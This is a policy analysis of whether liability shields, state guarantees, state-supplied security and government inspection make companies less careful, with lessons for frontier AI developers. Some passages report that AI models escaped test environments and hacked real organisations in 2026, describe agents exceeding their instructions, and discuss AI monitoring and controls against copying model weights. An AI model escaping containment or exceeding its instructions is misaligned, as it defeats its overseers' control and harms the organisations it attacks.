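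The study supports the theory of moral hazard, but it does not show that makers' liability is unnecessary, because it deliberately excludes how makers responded. Even for new planes, the law removes only the part of the maker's liability that lies furthest in the future. At an interest rate of 7 percent, a dollar of damages payable in 18 years is worth about 30 cents today, so an engineer designing a plane in 1995 still had most of the old reasons to make it safe.

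A liability shield for frontier AI would cover models that the developer can still change. If a developer learns that its model helps hackers, it can retrain the model, restrict access or withdraw it the same day. Protection from lawsuits would weaken its reason to do so. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is more like an old plane, since the developer cannot recall the copies. But expecting a shield would still affect the developer's decision to release the model.

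### German banks that lost a state guarantee

A state can also protect a company by guaranteeing its debts, as critics fear the US government might do for a failing AI developer. Until 2001, German local governments guaranteed the debts of the savings banks they owned, so creditors would get their money back even if a bank's loans went bad. Private banks complained to the European Commission that this was an unfair subsidy, and on 17 July 2001 Germany agreed to end it. The decision was not prompted by a banking crisis, so its effects are easier to isolate.

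Economic theory does not predict whether the banks should have taken more risk or less. Creditors whose money is guaranteed have no reason to watch what a bank does with it, so removing the guarantee should make the bank more cautious. But a guaranteed bank can borrow cheaply and expects larger profits, which it would lose if it failed. Removing the guarantee reduces those profits, so the bank has less to lose by taking risks, as in Evans and Gilpatric's model.

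*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) studied the savings banks from 1996 to 2006 and concluded that the guarantee had encouraged them to take risks. The 2012 version measured each business borrower's risk of bankruptcy with a Z-score, which is calculated from the company's accounts and is higher for safer companies. After the decision to remove the guarantee, the average borrower's score was 7.7 percent higher. The average loan shrank by 17.5 percent, and borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest even though they were safer.

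The banks dropped some risky customers and became choosier about new ones. The banks that had made the riskiest loans under the guarantee changed the most. Their borrowers' average score rose by 0.29, compared with 0.08 at the more cautious savings banks.

To check whether all German banks had become more cautious, Gropp and colleagues compared the 452 savings banks with 877 banks that the decision did not affect. This comparison used a different score, the logarithm of each bank's distance from insolvency.

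| Group | Safety score, 1995–2000 | Safety score, 2001–2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings banks | 3.18 | 3.68 | +0.50 |
| Other German banks | 4.26 | 3.62 | −0.64 |

The savings banks started out riskier than the other banks and ended up about as safe. Their score improved by 1.14 relative to the other banks, but more than half of that came from a decline in the other banks' scores. If those banks took on some customers the savings banks had turned away, the comparison counts the same loans twice. The savings banks' own improvement is harder to dismiss, because it happened during a recession in Germany.

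Creditors seem to have caused at least part of the change. Around the time of the announcement, the extra interest investors demanded on savings banks' bonds over government bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while it hardly moved for other banks. The savings banks then shifted partly from bonds and similar debt to customers' deposits, which deposit insurance still guaranteed.

The same agreement had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, the larger regional banks that belonged to the German states and the savings banks. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) found that after July 2001 the Landesbanken lent to riskier companies than other banks did and charged them lower interest rates. The change was greatest at the Landesbanken that expected the largest fall in their credit ratings.

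Fischer and colleagues blame the way the guarantee ended. The banks could keep issuing guaranteed bonds until July 2005. For four years, they knew their future profits would shrink, but their creditors still had no reason to restrain them. They borrowed heavily while the guarantee lasted. They also moved into the market for short-term debt backed by mortgages and other loans, and by 2006 seven Landesbanken sponsored 8.4 percent of such debt worldwide.

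The savings banks had the same four-year transition and became more cautious, so the length of the transition cannot be the whole explanation. The Landesbanken depended much more on the bond market, so they had more future profit to lose. They were also large enough for investors to expect a rescue, while the average savings bank, with €1.8 billion in assets, could fail without endangering the financial system. But the sample included only eight Landesbanken, so the decisions of a few managers could have influenced the result.

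Frontier developers have more in common with the Landesbanken. They are few and large, they need constant outside finance, and some officials consider them vital to national security. If the government withdrew a written guarantee from such a company, its lenders might assume that an unwritten one remained. The German case also suggests that a government ending an AI indemnity should not let developers enrol new models for several more years, because they might rush out their riskiest models while taxpayers still covered the damage.

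### Space launches and childhood vaccines

Two other protected industries have produced much less evidence. Since 1988, American law has divided the cost of a commercial launch accident between the company and the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the largest loss to outsiders that it can reasonably expect from a launch, and the company must carry insurance for that amount. The government is supposed to pay claims above that amount, up to a much higher limit.

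Under the U.S. Code, the government pays only if Congress provides the money. A commentator at Ground Based Space Matters argues that this promise is not true indemnification and is puzzled that the industry values it so highly. Congress has nevertheless kept renewing the arrangement, most recently until September 2028, SpaceNews reported.

GAO found in 2012 that no outside claim had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance, so the government's promise to cover larger claims was untested. The indemnity could still have made companies less careful, because even a tenfold increase in risk would probably not have produced such a claim. Suppose the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 per launch for a careful company and 1 in 10,000 for a careless company. The FAA had licensed about 676 launches and re-entries by 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and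 Reentry Regulations* (2025). The chance of getting through all 676 without a claim that large would have been about 99 percent if every company had been careful, and about 93 percent if every company had been careless.

The lack of claims does not show that the indemnity made companies careless either. The promise could have influenced managers even if no one ever used it. To find out, researchers would need to study smaller failures and compare companies with and without the cover. But every licensed American company had the cover, and GAO noted that China, France and Russia offered theirs without any limit. A comparison between countries would mostly reflect differences between their rockets.

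The FAA also reviews the safety of proposed launches and can fine a company or suspend its licence. In 2024 it proposed penalties of $633,009 against SpaceX for allegedly breaking the terms of its licence during two launches. Even if researchers could show that American launches had stayed safe, they could not tell whether the companies' caution or the FAA's supervision was responsible.

Vaccine makers' record is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, after lawsuits had led several companies to stop making vaccines. People who believe that a covered vaccine injured them must first claim compensation from a federal fund. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Act also prevents them from suing manufacturers over a vaccine's design. A flat tax on vaccines pays for the fund, so a company with a safer vaccine doesn't pay less.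 On its own, this arrangement should weaken manufacturers' financial incentive to improve their vaccines.

But the government kept its other controls. The FDA still had to license each vaccine, and the Act required health workers to report certain injuries. In 1999 the maker of a new rotavirus vaccine withdrew it about a year after its approval, because injury reports, rather than a lawsuit, had linked it to a bowel obstruction in infants.

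This evidence does not show that liability made no difference. The protection applied to the routine childhood vaccines together, so there was no similar unprotected group to compare them with. Injury reporting also expanded after the Act, so a rise in reported injuries could reflect more dangerous vaccines or better reporting by doctors.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The industries differ in who else could prevent the harm, what the government continued to check, and how often events occurred that researchers could count.

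| Industry | Who else could reduce the harm | Government checks that remained | What researchers could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Physicians | FDA approval | Approvals and treatments |
| Small aircraft | Owners and pilots | FAA rules on inspections and pilots | About 1,800 accidents in 1993 |
| German savings banks | Creditors | Bank supervision | Loans to about 88,000 businesses |
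| Space launches | Almost nobody on the ground | FAA licences | No claims above companies' insurance, as of 2012 |
| Childhood vaccines | Physicians, to a limited extent | FDA licences and injury reports | Injuries, but with no unprotected group |
| Frontier AI in the US | Businesses that use the models, but rarely the public | Voluntary testing, with no federal licence | Minor incidents, reported unevenly |

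Small planes became safer because the people who lost the right to sue could reduce the danger themselves. Tabarrok calls owners and pilots the "least cost avoiders", meaning that they could prevent accidents at the lowest cost. Congress recognised that not everyone is in that position. People on the ground have no say in whether a pilot flies at night, for example, and according to AVweb's *GARA*, they can still sue the maker if a plane of any age injures them.

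Most victims of an AI disaster would be in the same position as the people on the ground. A hospital that uses an AI agent can limit which records the agent can open, and might do so more carefully if it couldn't sue the developer. A family that catches an engineered virus could not have taken any such precaution.

A shield modelled on the aircraft law would therefore limit claims by businesses that use AI but not claims by the public. It could also borrow another exception that AVweb describes, under which a maker loses its protection if it knowingly misled the FAA or concealed information from it. A developer that hid a dangerous test result from the government would then have to pay claims in full.

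Helland and Tabarrok warn that their result may not apply elsewhere, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots know a great deal about safety. Even businesses that use AI are less able to protect themselves than pilots are. The owner of an old plane can hire a mechanic to inspect it, but a business that rents access to an AI model usually cannot examine how the developer trained it, and the developer may replace the model within months.

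None of these industries shows what happens when a state removes liability without a regulator to take its place. The device makers were protected only for products the FDA had approved, and the savings banks remained under supervision after they lost their guarantee. American AI developers need no federal licence, so a general liability shield would remove liability with no such oversight in place. The evidence from devices and vaccines doesn't show that such a shield would be safe, because approval and monitoring may have kept those products safe.

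If a government shielded AI developers, researchers would struggle to measure the effect. They could not usefully compare a state that had a shield with states that did not, because developers sell the same models everywhere. If a federal shield covered only models above a certain size, researchers could compare those with slightly smaller ones, but there are few frontier developers, and they could adjust the size of their models to qualify.

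Researchers could count minor incidents, such as agents exceeding their instructions, if developers had to report them under the same rules before and after the change, but these counts would leave out disasters. In the 2008 version of the aircraft study, minor accidents fell sharply while major ones showed no clear change, so a developer's record on small failures may be a poor guide to how carefully it guards against large ones.

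## Does security supplied by the state replace a company's own?

Free protection from thieves can make a company less careful, even though the company still loses its property if they succeed. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker set out the standard economic theory in 1972, distinguishing self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. Buying insurance gives people less reason to limit the size of a loss, but it can encourage them to prevent one if the insurer charges careful customers less. A government that protects a company for free can't encourage care this way because it charges no premium.

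Research on policing, reviewed in *Private Protection and Public Policing* (Hickey, Mongrain and colleagues, 2015), shows that public protection displaces some private precautions and makes others more useful. Bartel found in 1975 that people wanted less private protection when governments spent more on public protection. Philipson and Posner found in 1996 that the share of homes with burglar alarms fell as public efforts against crime improved. But some precautions depend on the police. Ayres and Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars fitted with Lojack, but the device would have been worthless if nobody had followed the signal.

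Hickey and colleagues also present a model in which public protection can make a private precaution more or less effective against each attempted crime, and usually reduces the number of attempts. With fewer attempts to guard against, even a precaution that works better with police help can become less worth buying.

As an invented example, suppose a developer would lose $10 billion if someone stole its best AI model, and a monitoring system costs $180 million a year. The government offers to respond whenever the system raises an alarm.

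| Situation | Chance of an attempted theft each year | Success rate without monitoring | Success rate with monitoring | Yearly value of monitoring to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state help | 10% | 60% | 40% | $200 million |
| State responds to alarms | 10% | 60% | 10% | $500 million |
| State responds, and many thieves give up | 3% | 60% | 10% | $150 million |

In the third case the developer cancels the monitoring. If thieves cannot tell, the yearly chance of a theft is 1.8 percent, which is lower than the 4 percent before the state helped but six times the 0.3 percent with monitoring. If a theft would also do $10 billion of harm to the public, the monitoring is worth $300 million to society and the developer should have kept it.

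### Where a reactor owner's duty ends

American nuclear plants have the longest record of dividing security between a company and the state. In 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, the government exempted owners from defending against foreign armed forces. The rule, section 50.13 of the nuclear regulations, covers attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person", according to FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*.

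Owners do have to defend against the "design basis threat" described in section 73.1. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* defines it as the most severe attack that a plant's own security force must be able to repel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a general description but withholds details such as the attackers' weapons.

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the NRC gave plant owners more responsibility for security. In April 2003 it ordered them to strengthen their guard forces, add patrols and barriers, stop vehicles further from the plant and screen workers more thoroughly. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) turned the main features of these orders into a permanent rule. Owners now had to prepare for several groups attacking at once from different directions, for bombs carried by boat and for cyberattacks.

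The federal government also did more to protect the plants, mainly through tighter aviation security. Public and private protection rose together, but private protection rose only because the NRC required it. According to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman 2026), the industry objected to the cost and fought the stronger requirements throughout. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long campaigned for stricter rules.

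Hijacked aircraft posed the hardest problem. About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule asked for steel shields around reactors or similar barriers. The NRC rejected the idea and left the job of stopping aircraft to the armed forces and the aviation agencies. But it required owners to plan for the fires and explosions that a crash might cause, and to be able to keep the reactor cool afterwards, tasks that only people at the plant could carry out.

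The NRC required owners to defend against ground attacks by up to the largest force that private guards, who cannot legally use the most powerful military weapons, could reasonably be expected to defeat. Critics complained that this standard was based on what owners could afford instead of what terrorists could do. The NRC denied that it had considered cost when setting the standard, but the standard leaves a gap if attackers are too strong for the guards and soldiers arrive too late.

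Some of the same critics wanted a clear line between the owner's responsibility and the government's. The NRC said such a line was neither possible nor desirable, and that it expected guards to keep fighting an attack larger than the one they had trained for. It also opposed replacing the owner's guards with federal ones, which it had no power to do. It feared that the reactor would be harder to keep safe during an attack if the plant had two sets of employees under different commanders.

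The 1967 rule defines attackers by who they are, while the design basis threat defines them by what they can do. Defining them by capability suits AI better, because investigators may need months to work out who was behind a cyberattack, and a developer excused from stopping foreign governments would have an incentive to blame one. If the developer's duty depended on the attackers' skill, testers could imitate an attack at the required skill level and see whether the developer stopped it.

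Mock attacks have given the NRC this kind of evidence. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of them the attackers simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown. The owners had known about the tests and strengthened their security beforehand. The industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC briefly did so that summer. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to run such exercises at every plant every three years, and since then about 5 to 10 percent of plants have failed each year, according to Lyman.

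The early failures are poor evidence of moral hazard. Owners were already responsible for defending against an armed ground assault, so the exemption for enemy states does not explain why so many could not. The later improvement is also hard to interpret, because the rules, the guards and the tests all changed. But it came after the government required owners to do more and checked the results.

The NRC has since begun to reverse that policy. In April 2026 its commissioners agreed that by 2028 owners would run the exercises themselves while NRC staff watched. The agency also lets owners of new reactors rely on the local police instead of their own security forces. This directly replaces private protection with public protection, so researchers could eventually make a useful comparison between new and old plants, though much would depend on how quickly the police could arrive.

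### How three protesters reached a uranium store

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which makes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three protesters cut through three fences and defaced the outside of the building that holds the uranium before a guard saw them.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes a series of failures, including a broken camera covering the place where the protesters entered. It had been out of service for about six months. The Department of Energy required repairs of critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but the contractor that managed the site classed cameras as less than critical, so repairs could wait. A similar weapons plant in Texas classed them as critical.

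Y-12 relied on guards to make up for the broken equipment. On the night of the break-in, one guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another had the protesters on a camera screen but did not notice them. When guards heard hammering on the wall, they assumed it was maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to reach the scene stayed in a patrol car to take a phone call and noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender.

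Federal officials knew the repairs were late. They told the inspector general that under a new system of contractor oversight they could no longer intervene if the contractor had recorded the fault and sent guards to cover for it. One said they had instructions to check whether the contractors did the work, not how they did it. The officials' favourable reports to headquarters drew on the contractors' self-assessments. Officials and contractors both received a daily list of faulty equipment, but neither group worked out how the faults together affected the site's security.

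The government had also divided security between two companies. One managed the fences, cameras and alarms, and the other supplied the guards. The guard company raised many concerns about a new security system, but the other company's project manager postponed dealing with a number of them. In December 2011 federal officials told the site to plan for less security money, and the guard company responded by ending its nightly patrols inside the site.

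Y-12 shows how several layers of protection can each weaken because another exists. Maintenance staff could leave a camera broken, and officials could let them, because guards would check the area. A senior official thought that false alarms and too much reliance on such substitutes might have made the guards complacent. The case does not show that state protection displaces private care, because the uranium belonged to the government and taxpayers paid for all of its security. The contractors were also unusual in that the state indemnified them for nuclear accidents.

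Afterwards the government put the guards under the main contractor and threatened to end that company's contract. A month after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard's patrol car. Security Magazine reported that the inspector general partly blamed the government's "eyes on, hands off" oversight for the leak.

### Airport screeners and defence suppliers

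Airport screening is the clearest case of the state taking over a company's security work. Until late 2001, American airlines hired contractors to screen passengers under federal rules. The General Accounting Office reported in 2000 that screeners had missed 13 percent of dangerous objects in official tests in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987. At 19 large airports, annual screener turnover averaged 126 percent. An airline that paid for better screeners would have borne the whole cost but shared the benefit with other airlines whose passengers used the same checkpoint.

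In November 2001 Congress gave airport screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration. Its screeners also did badly, and in 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had gotten mock weapons or explosives past them in 67 of 70 tests. The tests before and after the change differed too much to tell whether screening got better or worse.

Congress let five airports, including San Francisco, keep private screeners, and other airports later joined them. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office found that airports with private screeners did slightly better than the national average on some measures and slightly worse on others, but it could not attribute the differences to who employed the screeners. This is unsurprising, because the Transportation Security Administration also set the procedures and paid the contractors at those airports. The comparison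 is therefore weak evidence about moral hazard, which would depend on whether airlines neglected the security duties they still had.

Companies that make weapons for the US government could be a closer comparison for AI developers. They must protect military information on their own computers, and federal agencies will test their defences for free. If state help displaces private effort, suppliers that use the free tests might spend less on their own security. But in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared these rules with those in several other industries and found too little public data on companies' security to tell which rules worked best.

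### Five levels of security for model weights

The most important thing for an AI developer to protect is a model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024) cited estimates that OpenAI had spent $78 million on training GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

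RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security by the attackers each level should stop. They identified 38 distinct ways of stealing weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
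| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and the company's own employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Level 5 would be extremely hard for a company to reach alone. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes attackers at this level as having extensive resources and expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". A company cannot easily prepare for methods that only intelligence agencies know about. Nor can it check whether a job applicant has secret ties to a foreign government. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the US government could share intelligence, help to vet staff and give developers access to its own teams of test attackers. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, has since proposed a national programme to reach level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which includes work on hardware, software, personnel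 and buildings.

Help of this kind should mostly complement a developer's own security. A warning about a foreign hacking group is of little use to a company that lets its researchers keep weights on their laptops, and guards at a data centre cannot stop an employee from sending a file abroad. A developer would have to do most of the work for levels 1 to 3 before the state's contribution helped much.

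The risk of moral hazard is greatest around level 4, which a rich company might reach with enough effort. The company has less reason to make that effort than its fear of rivals suggests, because a foreign intelligence agency that stole its model might keep the theft secret and use the model for hacking, which would do the company little harm. If the government also promised to deal with foreign states, a developer might stop at level 3 and call the rest national defence. For nuclear reactors, the NRC required owners to defend against any threat that private guards could reasonably be expected to handle, and it required more of them when the threat grew.

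That boundary would need to move quickly for AI. Nevo expects AI models to make less well-funded hackers more capable, so a criminal gang may soon be able to carry out an attack that only a state could in 2024. If the developer's duty depended on who the attacker was, the developer would become responsible for stopping that attack without any warning that its task had become harder.

### What developers have promised

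Several leading developers have published safety frameworks in which they promise to strengthen security as their models become more dangerous. Mitch and colleagues point out that these promises are not legally binding and differ on which abilities trigger stronger security and which measures follow. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security because it could not rule out that its newest model might help someone make biological weapons. Google did the same when a Gemini model came close to the company's threshold for help with damaging cyberattacks.

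Under its 2025 standard, Anthropic would try on its own to stop criminals, terrorists and most other thieves, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that singled out the company. In its framework of the same year, Google cautioned that one developer's security would do much less good if others did not adopt similar measures. Someone who wanted a dangerous model could steal it from the least careful company.

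In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. It said some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It gave RAND's level 5 as an example, because RAND had judged that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

This change could be an admission that no company can defeat the best state hackers alone. It could also be an early sign of moral hazard, if Anthropic expected the government to take over the work. Anthropic was probably not responding to help it had already received, because the change came months before the June executive order and the October guidance. Its spending on the security levels it could reach by itself would be better evidence, but developers do not publish such figures.

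### What American agencies supply

By late 2026 the US government was giving developers mostly advice and warnings. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models through distillation, training one model on the answers of another. The companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Such a warning supplements a developer's own security work, because the developer still has to find and block the suspicious accounts.

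The most detailed advice came on 16 October, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) recounts that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations that summer. The guidance therefore deals mainly with AI agents that exceed their instructions and much less with theft by outsiders.

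Even so, some of the measures would hinder both. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers of advanced AI to give agents access only to what their task requires, route agents' internet connections through a monitored gateway, and close off channels through which an agent could copy model weights. It also advises them to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the developer's security, prepare ways to shut an agent down quickly, rehearse for incidents, and work with independent auditors.

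The agencies took on almost none of this work. The practices call for developers to tell the government about incidents, but do not commit federal staff to guarding data centres or watching company networks. NSA (2026) "strongly" encouraged organisations to adopt the practices but set no penalty for those that do not. The electricity industry's experience suggests that some will not adopt them. Its security and reliability standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. Mitch and colleagues report that in 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise companies that broke the standards.

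Like the audits under the White House accord, the practices could still be used in court against a developer that ignored them or in defence of one that followed them.

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has cut its own security because the government offered help. Developers have had little help to respond to so far, and much of it has consisted of requests that they do more. The publicly known security failures have other explanations. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees who in 2024 described a lax attitude to security at leading developers and blamed the race to build more powerful systems. The escapes in the summer of 2026 came before the October guidance. According to Johnson, security experts said that the test environments lacked proper technical barriers and outside monitoring. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress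 that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they were testing, because there was too much data for people to read.

The lack of evidence does not show that developers would stay careful if the state did more. A company that cut its security staff after federal experts began testing its defences would have no reason to announce it, and both sides would keep the details secret. Outsiders would probably learn of the change only after a theft, and perhaps not even then, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

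## Do companies rely on government inspectors to find their faults?

Public records cover inspection in older industries much better than security at AI companies. In the care model, a company stops paying for any check that the government will do for free. Some American meat plants did roughly this for decades, but workplaces in California became safer after a government inspector visited.

### The morning inspection at meat plants

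Federal inspectors examine every carcass at American slaughter plants that sell across state lines. They work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Agriculture Department. Until 1997 they also checked that each plant was clean before it could start work in the morning.

For GAO's *Improving Sanitation and Federal Inspection at Slaughter Plants* (1981), auditors and FSIS supervisors made surprise visits to 62 randomly chosen plants in six states, and the supervisors rated sanitation unacceptable at 11. The auditors saw cleaners follow inspectors on their morning rounds and deal with each fault as the inspectors pointed it out. At one meat plant, a supervisor thought the managers were using the chief inspector as their foreman, because employees did only what the inspector made them do. At a poultry plant, the inspector had found fault with the carcass chiller on 22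 of the 51 days the auditors reviewed.

Managers lost little by working this way. Inspectors began their rounds about an hour before slaughter, which often left enough time to clean up whatever they found. FSIS could not fine a plant, and it rarely closed one by withdrawing its inspectors. A manager who paid someone to check the plant first would mostly have paid for work the inspector did for free. GAO suggested fines, or inspections so late that fixing any fault would delay the day's work. The Agriculture Department doubted that it could apply fines fairly.

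The Department described the same habit in FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), the rule that overhauled meat inspection. Some plants assumed they could sell their meat if the inspector found no problem. In extreme cases, inspectors led "bucket brigades" of plant employees through the morning clean-up. FSIS had a reason to stress the old system's faults, since it was arguing for a new one, but GAO's auditors had seen much the same thing in 1981.

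Inspectors judged meat by sight, smell and touch, which cannot detect bacteria, so a plant that relied on them could miss the main danger. FSIS estimated that contaminated meat and poultry caused as many as 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year.

Many plants did more than the inspectors required. When GAO contacted 157 plants in the early 1990s, 76 were running their own periodic tests for microbes. In one set of visits, FSIS found that fewer than half of the plants accounted for 90 percent of the sanitation faults, and that the better plants often had written cleaning procedures. Since all of these plants had government inspectors, inspection alone cannot explain why some were dirty. Inspection may have let careless managers stay careless, but there were no similar plants without inspectors to compare them with, and the same managers might have cleaned even less without inspection.

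### Giving the job back to the plants

The 1996 rule made each plant responsible for finding its own faults. From January 1997, every plant had to write down its daily cleaning procedures, name the employees responsible for them and keep records of what they did. If the procedures failed, the plant had to deal with any contaminated meat and keep the problem from recurring. Plants no longer had to wait for an inspector's permission to start work. FSIS also stopped approving their drawings and equipment in advance (FSIS 1997).

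FSIS phased in a second duty, hazard analysis, between 1998 and 2000, starting with the largest plants. A plant had to work out where contamination could enter its process, choose the steps at which it could prevent this, and set a measurable limit for each step, such as a maximum temperature. Employees then had to check that the process stayed within these limits and record what they did when it didn't. Inspectors still examined every carcass, as the law required, but otherwise they mainly checked whether the plant's own system worked.

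Slaughter plants also had to test carcasses for *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, while FSIS tested meat for *Salmonella*. The figures below come from FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella and Campylobacter Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry* (2021).

| Period | Chicken carcasses with *Salmonella* | Ground beef samples with *Salmonella* |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| 1998–2003 | 11.2% | 2.8% |
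| 2005 | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| 2006 | 11.4% | 2.0% |
| 2007 | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| 2008 | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| 2010 | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| 2014 | 3.8% | 1.6% |

FSIS warns against comparing results from before and after 2006, because that year it began testing the worst plants more often. That change should have raised the recorded contamination rates, so the later fall in chicken contamination was probably real.

Contamination was well below the baseline in the first years of the new system, but the improvement in chicken did not last. *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* (Ollinger and Bovay, 2020) reports that the share of chicken samples with *Salmonella* rose by more than half between 2000 and 2005, and attributes the rise to weak incentives. A plant passed if no more than 12 of 51 carcasses tested positive, and FSIS would tighten this standard only if contamination fell across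 the industry. Plants that wanted to keep the lenient standard had no reason to do better than it required, unless a customer insisted.

FSIS also lost its strongest penalty in December 2001, when a federal appeals court ruled that it could not close a plant for failing the *Salmonella* standard, since the bacteria might already have been in the meat when it arrived. *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (CIDRAP News, 2001) reported that the case concerned a Texas meatpacker, Supreme Beef Processors. The ruling cannot be the whole explanation, because contamination of ground beef fell by 59 percent while that of chicken rose. One possible reason is that FSIS treated ground beef containing any amount of one dangerous strain of *E. coli* as illegal to sell, and precautions against that strain may also have reduced *Salmonella*.

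### What happened when results became public

In 2006 FSIS warned chicken plants that it would publish their results unless at least 90 percent of them kept positive tests at or below half the permitted number. In March 2008 it began naming the plants that missed this target. Ollinger and Bovay found that plants of all kinds improved after the warning, while publication mainly improved those already doing better. They had no comparison group, because FSIS inspected all but the smallest plants. Many buyers also set stricter standards of their own, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

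*Moral hazard under discrete information disclosure* (Bovay, 2020) examines plants' behavior more closely. FSIS tested one carcass a day until it had a set of 51. From 2006 to 2011, a plant with six or fewer positive results reached the top category. If its first 45 tests were all negative, a plant could fail the last six and still reach that category, so a manager who cared only about the category could relax for the last six days.

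Bovay found signs of this. Under one version of the policy, plants' results got worse once the plants were certain to stay off the public list. When FSIS did not publish the names of plants that exceeded the limit, results also got worse at plants that had already exceeded it. When exceeding the limit did put a plant on the public list, its later results did not change significantly.

These comparisons are more convincing than Bovay's estimates of how each policy change affected the whole industry. Bovay calculates that stricter standards in 2011 more than doubled the average contamination rate, yet FSIS's figures show a fall from 6.5 percent in 2011 to 4.3 percent in 2012. Bovay estimates a policy's effect from a sudden jump on the date it began, which other short-term changes could also cause. The comparisons within a set of tests follow plants over a few weeks, when other conditions are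 likely to have changed much less.

Both studies suggest that plants took *Salmonella* tests more seriously when the results had consequences. They do not show that the tests made plants less careful. Both call the plants' behaviour moral hazard, but they use the term to mean that a seller neglects a quality buyers cannot see, which a plant could do even if the government did no testing.

### Random inspections in California

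The best evidence on inspection comes from California, where the workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that Cal/OSHA could have chosen but did not. They matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, and picked the closest in number of employees when there were several.

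Inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint, which can make inspections look harmful. Inspections can also look helpful because injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year. Choosing workplaces to inspect at random, as Oregon did with people in its Medicaid lottery, avoids both problems.

Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected companies relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Levine (2012) reported these figures in testimony to Congress and added that the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the logs that employers keep for inspectors. Companies often keep their logs more thoroughly after an inspection, so the logs could show more injuries even at a workplace that had become safer.

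The inspections did no detectable economic harm. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Employment was 2.7 percent higher at the inspected companies, with a margin of error from 0.5 percent lower to 5.8 percent higher, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The effect on sales is less certain, because the data are consistent with anything from an 8.4 percent fall to an 8.8 percent rise.

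These employers evidently did not leave safety to the government after a visit. They could hardly have done so, since the inspector might not return for years. Levine suggests that companies may have corrected specific violations, learned from the inspector, or paid more attention to safety. The study does not show which mattered most.

The study also does not measure what would happen if inspections stopped altogether. The companies in the comparison group knew that Cal/OSHA might inspect them too, which may already have made them more careful. The study covered only single-site companies and one agency, Cal/OSHA. Levine notes that several older studies, which lacked random selection, found no effect on injuries.

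### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

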